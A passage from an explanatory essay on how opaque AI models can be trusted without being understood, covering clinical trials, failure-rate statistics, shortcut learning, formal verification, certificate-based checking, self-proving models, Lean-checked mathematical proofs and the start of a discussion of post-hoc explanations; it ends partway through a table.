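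The second purpose Krishnan discusses is preventing discrimination. A bank can compare its model's results for different groups, look for bias in the training data, and submit artificial applications that differ only in the applicant's neighbourhood. It can do all of this without knowing the model's internal steps. Buijsman largely agrees but notes that such checks may not find every problem. They also miss refused loan applicants who would have repaid, since nobody can count them.

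The third purpose is combining a model's output with a human judgement. Suppose that half the scans sent to a clinic show cancer, and that a radiologist and a model are each right nine times out of ten. If their errors are independent and both report cancer, the probability of cancer is

(0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.81 / 0.82 ≈ 99 percent

If they use the same evidence and always make the same mistakes, the probability remains 90 percent even when they agree. It therefore matters which features of the scan each relies on. Krishnan thinks people can learn this about a model by studying its training data and testing how it responds to different features, without following its calculations.

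When the radiologist and the model disagree, the same figures give a probability of 50 percent. Two people in this position would ask for each other's reasons, and Buijsman doubts that a list of features is an adequate substitute. A clinic could instead record disagreements and see who turned out to be right. That would work for common kinds of disagreement, but collecting enough rare ones would take a very long time.

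Krishnan accepts that scientists may need explanations to discover causes, and that the public may reject opaque models even when their outputs deserve belief.

### Believing a result and acting on it

A model's reliability can at most justify believing its predictions, but doctors also have to decide how to act on them. Durán and Jongsma make this point themselves with a model that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Suppose it correctly predicts a raised risk. Some doctors would think it safer to give antibiotics immediately, while others would think it safer to wait for the first symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups believe the prediction, so the model's record cannot settle their disagreement.

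Véliz and colleagues accept the distinction but doubt that it is always clear in practice. A diagnostic model may contain assumptions about what counts as a healthy or normal body. A recommendation for chemotherapy may depend on a judgement about how much pain is worth enduring for a longer life. The patient might weigh pain against longer life differently, but neither she nor her doctor can find out how the model weighted them. Durán and Jongsma suggest that such a system should offer several ranked treatments with their risks. That gives the patient a choice, although any ranking still depends on somebody's idea of what makes one treatment better than another.

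*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion about other high-stakes uses. Where a decision needs moral justification, the paper calls for sound human procedures around the machine's outputs, which it terms a moral "wrapper".

Moral considerations may also affect how reliable a model must be. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, use a well-known philosophical example. You see a long queue at the bank on a Friday and decide to pay in a cheque on Saturday, because you remember that the bank opens then. Your memory is probably good enough if a delay would cost you a small fine, but you ought to check the opening hours if it would be disastrous. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that a model's success rate has to be higher when mistakes do more harm.

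Schmidt and Blatt also object to calling a program reliable without saying who uses it. They have worked on a rescue robot that labels what it sees and maps radiation. If its screen shows "door, 100%", a new user may think there is no room for doubt, while someone who knows the system will be more careful. The radiation map works for solid sources, and a police officer who does not know about this limit could misread the map in a contaminated laboratory. Most users cannot investigate such limits themselves. Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do this, with access to a description of the system's main parts, design choices and known problems. They agree with Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, that people need some information about a system's insides to know what kinds of errors to expect.

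A model can also become unreliable without changing. Véliz and colleagues imagine a cancer model that has learned to predict severe tumours for patients from a postcode with a toxic factory. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the model may keep predicting severe tumours there, and some patients may have operations they do not need. Hardly anyone would notice, because a patient who recovers after unnecessary surgery looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials can reveal this kind of overtreatment.

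Using a model in a new place can have a similar effect. Durán mentions IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It was successful in the United States, but only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors in South Korea and Denmark. Agreement with local doctors is a rather weak test, since the doctors may be wrong, but such a large change would be reason enough to test the system again before using it in those countries.

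### A randomised trial of breast screening

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, is one of the best examples of validating a model by its results. Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a team led by the radiologist Kristina Lång randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this procedure or to one using a commercial program called Transpara. The program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists decided whom to call back for further tests.

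The team published the detection results in 2025 and the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The final paper adds *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
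| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who got a clear result | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI found more cancers with 44 percent less reading, and it did not produce more false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 12 percent lower, but chance could explain that difference, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The team had decided in advance to accept the new procedure if the trial ruled out a 20 percent increase, and the result met that standard.

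This is strong evidence for using the program in this way, and nobody had to explain how it calculates its scores. The trial also answers part of Schmidt and Blatt's objection, because it tested the program together with the people who used it. But these were fairly experienced radiologists in one part of Sweden, using one program and one make of mammography machine. The results are less certain to apply to a hospital with different equipment or to a later version of the program. They also don't show that fewer women will die. Some of the extra cancers might never have become dangerous, and it would take years of further follow-up to find out.

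### How many successes are enough?

Trials are good at comparing averages, but people also want to know that a model will almost never make a disastrous mistake. Suppose it has handled *n* independent cases without one. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, we can set this probability to 5 percent:

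(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

If a model passes 1,000 test cases without a failure, its failure rate could still be about 3 in 1,000, the upper end of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, the tester needs about 30,000 cases without a failure. Ten thousand would be far too few, because a model that fails on average once in 10,000 cases has a 37 percent chance of passing them all. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 47,000 cases in total to support the same claim.

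The formula also assumes that the cases are independent and come from the settings in which people will use the model. Ten scans from each of 3,000 patients are less informative than one scan from each of 30,000. If 1 percent of patients have a rare condition, a sample of 30,000 includes only about 300 of them, so the failure rate for this group could still be 1 in 100. Someone must also find out the right answer for every case. And if the developers retrain the model, the old record comes from tests of a different set of weights.

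Some philosophers think that even a very low failure rate may be too high if the failures are bad enough. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) responds to such an argument by Paul Humphreys. A face-recognition program might identify many suspects correctly and then place an innocent person at the scene of a crime. The mistake would barely change the program's success rate, but Humphreys thinks it can be serious enough for us to stop calling the program reliable.

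To separate random errors from systematic ones, Durán proposes running the program again under similar conditions. If the same serious error comes back, it is very unlikely to be bad luck, and people should look for a fault. This makes sense for a passing hardware fault, but it is less helpful for a neural network with fixed weights, which will normally repeat any mistake when given the same input, however rare such inputs are. Some failures also can't be rerun. The Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch in 1996 because software from Ariane 4 tried to store a number that was too large for the space available.

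When a system makes systematic errors, Durán looks for a reliability indicator that was inadequate, incorrect or missing. One program wrongly flagged a woman as a drug abuser because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. People had judged the program reliable without checking whether it could identify whom each medicine was for. This is a good diagnosis, but it came after the error, and to make it beforehand the program's users would have had to anticipate that some prescriptions were for pets.

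### Equal scores, different models

The 3/*n* rule applies only to cases like those in the test. Test cases set aside from the original data resemble the training cases in ways that later ones may not. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller, Moldovan and colleagues showed how much this resemblance can hide. Training is *underspecified* when many different models would do equally well on the test, so that something arbitrary, often the random numbers that training starts from, determines which one the developers get.

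D'Amour and colleagues trained the same type of image classifier 50 times, changing only the random numbers used in training. On ordinary test images the models looked interchangeable, with an average accuracy of about 76 percent and a standard deviation of only about 0.1 percentage points. The team then gave them stress tests, such as pixelated versions of the images. Average accuracy fell to about 20 percent, and the models differed considerably, with a standard deviation of more than 2 points. The team found similar differences among models for detecting diabetic eye disease when the images came from a type of camera not represented in the training data.

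Because many different models can be equally accurate, Rudin hopes to find a readable one among them. But another of those models may fail as soon as a hospital buys a new camera.

More recent work suggests that the problem is worse in some cases than in others. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal et al., 2025) compared 50 training runs of small language models, ten at each of five sizes, with up to 410 million weights. Most runs of the same size developed in very similar ways, but a few were outliers. The researchers could recognise these because they had other runs to compare them with. A company that trains a very large model once, at great expense, has no such comparison.

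Even a model that would come out the same way every time may have learned the wrong thing. In *shortcut learning*, a model relies on something that happens to accompany the right answer in the data. *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley, Liu and colleagues, 2018) gives a classic example, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but only 1.2 percent of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

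A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but 0.815 on images from a third source, Indiana University. Zech and colleagues also found that a network could identify which hospital system an image came from more than 99.9 percent of the time. This was a useful clue, because ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, would achieve an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data.

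Results like these help explain why Grote thinks opacity is harmful when it keeps people from ensuring that a model will work in new settings. But Zech and colleagues found the drop in performance by testing the network at another hospital, as London recommends. Their study is a reason not to rely on one convenient test. It does not show that people must understand a model, although understanding the network might have revealed the problem sooner.

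Much more capable models still rely on shortcuts. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested six leading models on six medical benchmarks that combine text and images. The models often chose the right answer even without the image, and small changes in wording could change their answers. A high score on such a benchmark may therefore be weak evidence that a model can read a scan. The researchers found this without looking inside the models, but they had to think of testing them without the images.

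### Proofs about neural networks

For some properties, people can use a proof instead of testing a sample of cases. In the *formal verification* of a neural network, a person specifies a range of inputs and a condition the output must meet. A program called a solver then tries to prove that the condition holds for every input in the range, or to find an input for which it fails.

Suppose a bank has a tiny network with two hidden units. Its inputs are an applicant's debt ratio, *D*, and income ratio, *R*, and the bank refuses anyone with a risk score *s* above 0.20. The network calculates

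*h*₁ = max(0, 3*D* − 0.1*R*)

*h*₂ = max(0, 0.9 − 0.1*R* − *D*)

*s* = 0.5*h*₁ + 0.3*h*₂

The bank wants to be sure it will never refuse a person with little debt and plenty of income, which it defines as *D* between 0 and 0.2 and *R* between 4 and 6. A solver might first find the largest possible value of each unit, which is 0.2 for *h*₁ and 0.5 for *h*₂. That limits the score to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is not low enough to rule out a refusal. But this calculation overestimates the highest possible score, because *h*₁ is largest when debt is high and *h*₂ is largest when debt is zero, so no applicant can have both.

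The solver therefore considers two cases. Where *h*₁ is zero, the score is 0.27 − 0.03*R* − 0.3*D*, which is never more than 0.15 in this range. Where *h*₁ is positive, the score is 0.27 + 1.2*D* − 0.08*R*, which is never more than 0.19, its value at *D* = 0.2 and *R* = 4. Both limits are below 0.20, so the network approves everyone in the range. This proof covers infinitely many combinations of debt and income, which no finite set of tests could do.

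Verifying a network is hard because each unit that could be either zero or positive can double the number of cases. With 300 such units there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, far too many to try one by one, so solvers try to rule out large groups of them at once. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues (2017) did this for networks with 300 hidden units from an experimental system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. One condition they checked concerned how the networks score the advice "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower.

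Solvers have improved greatly since then. α,β-CROWN, which has won the annual solver competition several times, can handle some image networks with millions of weights. The competition's benchmarks have included a classifier with about 138 million weights. At this scale, though, the proofs usually cover very small ranges of inputs, such as all the images that differ from one photograph by an almost invisible change in the pixels. Nobody is close to proving how language models with billions of weights behave in general.

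A proof may also fail to hold for the program that people run, because many solvers assume exact arithmetic while computers round their numbers. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2021) used these rounding errors to find inputs that violated a solver's guarantees.

Even with more powerful solvers, somebody would still have to write down the condition to check. People can do this when they know part of the rule for good decisions. A bank could require that more debt never lowers an applicant's risk score, all else being equal. The doctors in the asthma case could have required that a history of asthma never lower a patient's predicted risk, and a solver might have found the fault in an opaque network. But "approve the people who will repay" can't be written as a condition on the information in an application form, because it depends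 on what happens later.

For a network that reads mammograms, the condition usually verified is that it gives the same answer for one particular image and all nearly identical ones. A network can meet this condition even if its answer is wrong for all of those images. To prove that it always recognises cancer, someone would have to specify exactly which arrangements of pixels show cancer, and that specification would itself be a diagnostic program.

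## When can an output be checked without understanding what produced it?

Robbins thinks a mole diagnosis needs no explanation because a doctor can check it with a biopsy. In 2025 he extended this argument to all outputs that people can check independently, arguing that explaining them adds nothing of ethical value. He compares these outputs to his daughter telling him she has cleaned her room, which he can check by looking. But he can't check that way if she tells him school was great, so he might ask what made it great.

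Robbins calls an output *verifiable* if people can check it in this way. Sometimes another source settles the matter, such as a biopsy, or an identity card after a program has recognised a face. Sometimes the output helps to win a game, as when the Go program AlphaGo played a very unusual move against Lee Sedol in 2016. The program estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it, and people watching thought it strange or bad, but it turned out to be brilliant. Robbins counts choosing the "best" job candidate as not verifiable, because committees disagree about what makes a candidate good. Even if the new employee does well, someone the committee rejected might have done better. He also counts the output of generative AI as not verifiable, because people can verify the factual claims in a text but not the text itself.

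The line between outputs that can be checked and those that can't is not always clear. Robbins expects a doctor to order a biopsy whenever the model labels a mole cancerous. But few doctors would cut out a mole that the model labels harmless, so they are least likely to check for a missed cancer, the mistake that could kill the patient. In Go, a win shows that a player's moves together were good enough to beat that opponent, but some of them may still have been bad. Judging one move properly would require playing on from the same position many times, with and without it.

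Generative AI fits the scheme worst because its outputs range from love letters, which have no correct version, to computer programs and mathematical proofs, which people can check very strictly. Even "best" is well defined once people have agreed exactly what to measure. So the kind of output matters less than whether people have an exact specification and the resources to check against it.

### Why checking can be cheaper than finding

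A check saves work only if it is easier than doing the task again. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the computing theory blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But to check a given list of 300 names, a computer only has to look up 44,850 pairs. The list is a *certificate*, extra information supplied with an output that lets anyone check the output without trusting its source, whether that source is a neural network, a lucky guess or a known liar.

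This certificate is only available when the group exists. If a program reports that there is no such group, nobody knows of a short certificate that would always prove it. For some other problems, computer scientists have designed *certifying algorithms*, which supply a certificate whatever the answer is. Suppose a wedding planner wants to seat her guests at two tables so that no two enemies sit together. The certificate is a seating plan if one exists, and otherwise a ring with an odd number of guests in which each is an enemy of the next. With three mutual enemies, for instance, two must share a table.

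A certificate can also prove that something is the best. Suppose a navigation program finds a 12-kilometre route to the hospital and claims that no route is shorter. It can attach a number *d* to every junction, starting with 0 at home and reaching 12 at the hospital. For every road of length ℓ from a junction *u* to a junction *v*, the driver's own software then checks that

*d*(*v*) ≤ *d*(*u*) + ℓ

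If no road raises the number by more than its length in kilometres, any route from a place numbered 0 to one numbered 12 must be at least 12 kilometres long.

In 1989 the computer scientists Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed a way to check programs that supply no certificates. A *program checker* takes a program's answer to one question and may run the program on related questions. The checker must accept the answer if the program is always right, and must report a fault with high probability if this answer is wrong.

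One of their examples concerns two networks, G and H. The program reports that they are different, meaning that relabelling the points of one cannot produce the other. The checker picks one of the two at random, shuffles its labels and runs the program to test whether the result is the same network as G. If the report is true, a correct program will output yes for every copy of G and no for every copy of H. But if G and H are the same, their shuffled copies look alike, so the program's output can't depend on which network was picked, and each round has a one-half chance of exposing the error.

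Rūsiņš Freivalds had used randomness in a similar way in 1977 to check the product of two matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a program multiplies

A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8]

where a semicolon separates the rows. The correct product is [19 22; 43 50], but the program returns C = [19 22; 43 51], with one wrong entry. The checker picks a vector *r* of random 0s and 1s. It multiplies B by *r*, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times *r*. If C were correct, the two would always agree.

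| Random vector *r* | A(B*r*) | C*r* | Error exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | no |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | no |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | yes |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | yes |

Two of the four equally likely vectors expose the error. The chance of exposing an error is at least one half for matrices of any size and for any number of errors. Once the checker has chosen every number in *r* except the one that multiplies a particular wrong entry, changing that last number from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two results in that row, so the gap can't be zero for both values. After ten independent rounds, the chance of missing an error is at most (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

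Multiplying two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices the usual way takes a trillion multiplications, while ten rounds of checking take about 3 billion steps. Nobody has proved that finding 300 mutual friends must be harder than checking them, but there is now such a proof for matrices. As Computational Complexity reports, OpenAI showed in November 2026 that multiplying *n* × *n* matrices with the four arithmetic operations requires at least *n*^2.25 / 2 multiplications or divisions. A round of Freivalds's check needs only *n*² multiplications, not counting trivial multiplications by 0 or 1. So for very large matrices, checking a product is certain to take less computation than finding it.

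The figure of 1 in 1,024 applies to every pair of matrices and every error, whereas a clean test record applies only to cases like those in the test. It holds even for an error planted by someone who knows the method, as long as that person can't predict the random vectors.

### Models that prove their answers

A learned model can supply certificates too, if people train it to. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, describe *self-proving models*, which give an answer and then try to convince a *verifier* that it is correct. The verifier is a short program that people write by hand. It may send the model several rounds of questions before it accepts or rejects the answer, and it must have two properties:

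- *Completeness*: for every input, some prover can always convince the verifier of the correct answer.
- *Soundness*: for every input and every wrong answer, no prover can make the verifier accept with probability greater than *s*, a small number fixed in advance.

Soundness holds against every possible prover, including one with unlimited computing power that has read the verifier's code. Training therefore has to make the model good at proving correct answers, but it doesn't have to make the model honest. Amit and colleagues measure this proving ability by the share of typical inputs on which the verifier accepts.

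They tested the idea on greatest common divisors. The greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, and a proof consists of two whole numbers, here −1 and 3, such that

(−1) × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6

The verifier confirms that 6 = (−1) × 84 + 3 × 30 and that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide this sum, which is 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. A wrong answer always fails at least one of the two tests, so *s* is zero. For example, 12 equals (−2) × 84 + 6 × 30 but does not divide 30, while 3 divides both numbers but can't be written as a sum of whole-number multiples of them.

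Amit and colleagues trained small language models, with 6.3 million weights, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested them on 1,000 new pairs.

| What the model learned from | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers and proofs, then rewards when the verifier accepted | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and steps of the working | 98.6% | 96.0% |

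The model trained on answers alone is the most accurate, but its user cannot tell which 2 answers in 1,000 are wrong. The last model makes more mistakes, about 14 in 1,000, but the verifier rejects all of them, along with about 26 correct answers that the model failed to prove. The user can rely on the other 960 and work out the rejected 40 some other way.

If the inputs change, for example because a hospital buys a new camera, an ordinary model may start making mistakes that nobody notices. A self-proving model may also get worse, but its user would see more rejected answers rather than start accepting wrong ones.

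Euclid's method already finds greatest common divisors perfectly without a neural network, so the experiment shows only that such training can work. People still have to write a verifier for each task and prove it sound, and Amit and colleagues had to train a separate model for each task. In principle, verifiers can check a very wide range of tasks. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) describes a result showing that a verifier that can question two provers and compare their answers can quickly check computations that would take exponentially longer to carry out. But the computation must have an exactly defined result, so no verifier of this kind can confirm that a bank was right to refuse a loan.

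The guarantee also assumes that the checker makes no mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the classical theory treats the verifier as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly. A person reading a chatbot's argument can get tired and miss errors.

### A counterexample anyone can check

In July 2026 Claude Fable, a model made by Anthropic, helped to settle a famous problem in algebra called the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another list of the same length. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant tells mathematicians whether they can undo such a map close to a given point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, they can undo the whole map, so that no two points ever land in the same place. The counterexample takes three numbers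 *x*, *y* and *z* to

(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

Anyone can confirm with pencil and paper that the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). At the second point, *xy* is −3/2, so the first line gives −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two lines give 0. The other thing to check is that the determinant is −2 everywhere, which takes a short calculation.

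Finding the map was far harder. The mathematician Terence Tao explains why in his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The determinant of a map like this could contain 1,299 terms that vary from point to point, all of which have to cancel. A typical polynomial of this size has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so blind search would be very unlikely to succeed. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) independently confirmed the result with the proof-checking program Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the same day as the announcement.

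After the check, people still wondered why such a map exists. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen complain that the AI gave no explanation. They can explain why certain combinations of *x*, *y* and *z* appear in the formula, but not the numbers in front of them.

Tao explains more by connecting the map to polynomial multiplication. A linear polynomial times a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, so it can be split into a linear factor and a quadratic in three ways, which is why the map sends three points to the same place. Near any one of these splittings, a suitable normalisation lets us recover the factors from the product, so the map can be undone locally. But one step in his account relies on what he calls a miracle, for which he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation. He also notes that the three-number example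 leaves the conjecture open for maps of two numbers.

### What a proof checker leaves for people to read

Most mathematical results need a long argument, which can't be checked by putting a few values into a formula. Mathematicians increasingly write proofs in Lean, a programming language precise enough for a computer to check each step. They then don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, but they do have to trust Lean's checking program. Lean has had at least one bug that could have let it accept an invalid proof.

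In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a problem from 1979 about the difficulty of computing with additions and multiplications. The problem concerns the permanent of a square table of numbers, which is the sum of all the products formed by taking one number from each row, with no two from the same column. The determinant is the same sum with some terms subtracted, and people know fast ways to compute it. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparably fast method using additions and multiplications. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's proof came as a 70-page paper and roughly 73,000 lines of Lean. No mathematician had read the proof through when Anthropic posted it.

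People can rely on such a proof without reading all 73,000 lines, but someone has to read the *statement*, the claim that the proof establishes. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. The post gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

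That slip is fairly harmless, because Lean would not accept a proof of a false statement. A slip that makes the theorem too easy would be worse. If a typo required *n* to be at least 3 and also less than 3, no number would qualify, so the statement would be trivially true and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

The checked statement may also be different from the main claim. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Of the 290 theorems that came with code, Xena counts about 38 for which the code never states the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume it did.

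For some theorems, just reading the statement takes a lot of work. Axiom, an AI company, produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The definitions needed to state it take up around 5,600 lines, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the difficult ones. They are still a small part of the more than 250,000 lines the file draws on.

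### Correct but not understood

Mathematicians were arguing about unreadable proofs long before AI wrote any. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 cases, which took a computer more than a thousand hours to check. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that no mathematician could survey the whole proof, so accepting it meant accepting a kind of experimental evidence in mathematics. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that a proof-checking program could verify from beginning to end. This removed most of the remaining doubt about the theorem but did not provide a simple reason why four colours are enough.

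In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the mathematician William Thurston wrote that the controversy arose because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was. He thought mathematicians should measure their progress by how much they help people understand mathematics, with proofs as one way to do that.

As a young man, Thurston proved a series of important theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Other mathematicians soon left the subject, partly because they expected him to finish it and partly because his papers did little to pass on his way of thinking. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into explaining his ideas, and many people joined in. A proof checker would not have helped with foliations, because his proofs there were already correct.

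In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes learning that OpenAI had solved one of his favourite problems, which he had partly solved in 2016. He presumes the proof is correct because he understands that it has a Lean version, but he says he needs time to digest it. He is pleased that it starts where his own paper stopped. He found OpenAI's document setting out the model's reasoning "interesting but opaque".

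In a dialogue on Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow admits he can't get excited about reading the new proofs. He says that people mostly read proofs to learn techniques for proving other things, and that they can now ask a chatbot to adapt an old proof to a related problem. His co-author Bill replies that he reads them for enlightenment, much as he reads history.

Fortnow's own post about VP ≠ VNP is a good argument for reading at least some proofs. He explains that Anthropic's proof splits the problem into two cases and handles them by different methods. He concludes from what the theorem covers that it does not give researchers a technique for the more famous question of whether P equals NP. He could not have learned that from the Lean check. An engineer who only wants to use a theorem can do without this kind of understanding, but it is harder to do without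 when deciding what to work on next.

### Passing the tests and missing the point

Outside mathematics, people rarely have a complete specification of a correct output. Even a specification for an alphabetical list is easy to leave incomplete. A program that checks only whether the names are in order will accept an empty list.

Programmers usually check software by running automated tests, which specify only part of what the software should do. SWE-bench Verified, an AI benchmark, uses 500 real problems from open-source projects. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that each problem comes with two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once someone has fixed the problem. The other is meant to catch changes that break something else.

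*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the research organisation METR, compared these tests with the judgement of maintainers, the people who look after such software. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. To measure their strictness, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and they approved 68 percent of these. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

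Many of the rejections were for messy code or code that ignored the project's standards. The tests could not detect this, but it matters to the people who will maintain the code for years. Other changes broke something else in the project, and some did not properly fix the original problem. These last failures are more worrying because the tests existed to catch them.

The study provides little evidence about today's best models. The newest it included was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the models had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the work after criticism. METR thinks better instructions might solve many of the problems. The maintainers' judgement was also imperfect, since they rejected about a third of the human changes that their own projects had accepted. But the tests missed the same things whoever wrote the code, and a better model can make up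 for this only by working out what the maintainers want beyond passing the tests.

OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on this benchmark because they increasingly reflect how much of it a model saw during training. This makes the scores poor evidence of how a model will do on new problems. Memorisation matters less to someone checking a single output, because a memorised repair still fixes the code.

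### Checking a different prediction instead

Sometimes nobody can check the output in time to use it. A model may predict from a brain scan that a patient will develop Alzheimer's disease, and the doctor may have to wait years to find out whether the prediction was right. Patil and Heinrichs (2022), in *Verifiability as a Complement to AI Explainability*, propose that the model also predict from the scan things the doctor already knows, such as the patient's age and sex. If it predicted that an 80-year-old woman was a 45-year-old man, the doctor would have a good reason to distrust its Alzheimer's prediction as well.

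Patil and Heinrichs admit that the model could be wrong about everything at once, but they reply that this would be very unlikely if its predictions were somewhat independent. Independence would also make the check useless, however. Suppose a model misdiagnoses 100 of 1,000 patients and gets the age badly wrong for 100. If the two kinds of error are independent, about 10 patients will have both, so about 90 of the 900 patients whose age it got right will have a wrong diagnosis. That is still 10 percent, so the doctor learns nothing about the diagnosis from a correct age.

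Now suppose that the errors tend to occur together, perhaps because some scans are blurred, and that 60 patients have both. Then only 40 of the 900 have a wrong diagnosis, or about 4 percent, and a wrong age is a serious warning. The proposal therefore works only if the errors overlap, and measuring the overlap requires patients whose true diagnosis is already known. Patil and Heinrichs come close to accepting this when they suggest that a second model could turn the extra predictions into a measure of confidence, but that people would have to train it on past cases with reliable answers.

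They also acknowledge that each disease would probably need different extra predictions, which they do not know how to choose. They add that these predictions could make the main one less accurate if the tasks have little in common.

Their paper also suggests including a prediction that ought to fail. For the chest X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied, this could be predicting which hospital an image came from. Developers could train a model so that nobody can recover the hospital from its internal representation, then check that attempts to recover it are no better than guessing.

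A bank would have to choose carefully which extra predictions to use when checking its model. If the model correctly identified the ethnic background of applicants who had never stated it, that would show it had learned proxies for ethnicity, which is a reason to worry about its loan decisions. Extra predictions would not help check a model's choice of the best job candidate, because two hiring committees can agree on every fact about the candidates and still choose different people. Whether a patient will develop Alzheimer's, by contrast, is a matter of fact, even if nobody knows the answer yet.

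## How are explanations made after the fact, and what do they leave out?

Nobody can check whether a bank was right to refuse a loan, so the applicant is likely to ask for reasons instead. If the bank's model is opaque, it has to produce a post-hoc explanation. There are four common kinds, and the bank's tiny network with two hidden units is small enough for us to work out all four by hand. Written on one line, its risk score for a debt ratio *D* and an income ratio *R* is

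*s* = 0.5 × max(0, 3*D* − 0.1*R*) + 0.3 × max(0, 0.9 − 0.1*R* − *D*)

The applicant with *D* = 0.30 and *R* = 3.4 gets a risk score of 0.5 × 0.56 + 0.3 × 0.26 = 0.358. The bank refuses anyone who scores above 0.20, so it refuses her.

| Method | The question it answers | The answer for this applicant |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Which simple formula best imitates the model on applications like hers? | The score rises by 1.2 per unit of *D* and falls by 0.08 per unit of *R* |
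| Shapley values | How should we divide the gap between her score and an ordinary one among her features? | 0.180 to *D* and 0.088 to *R* |
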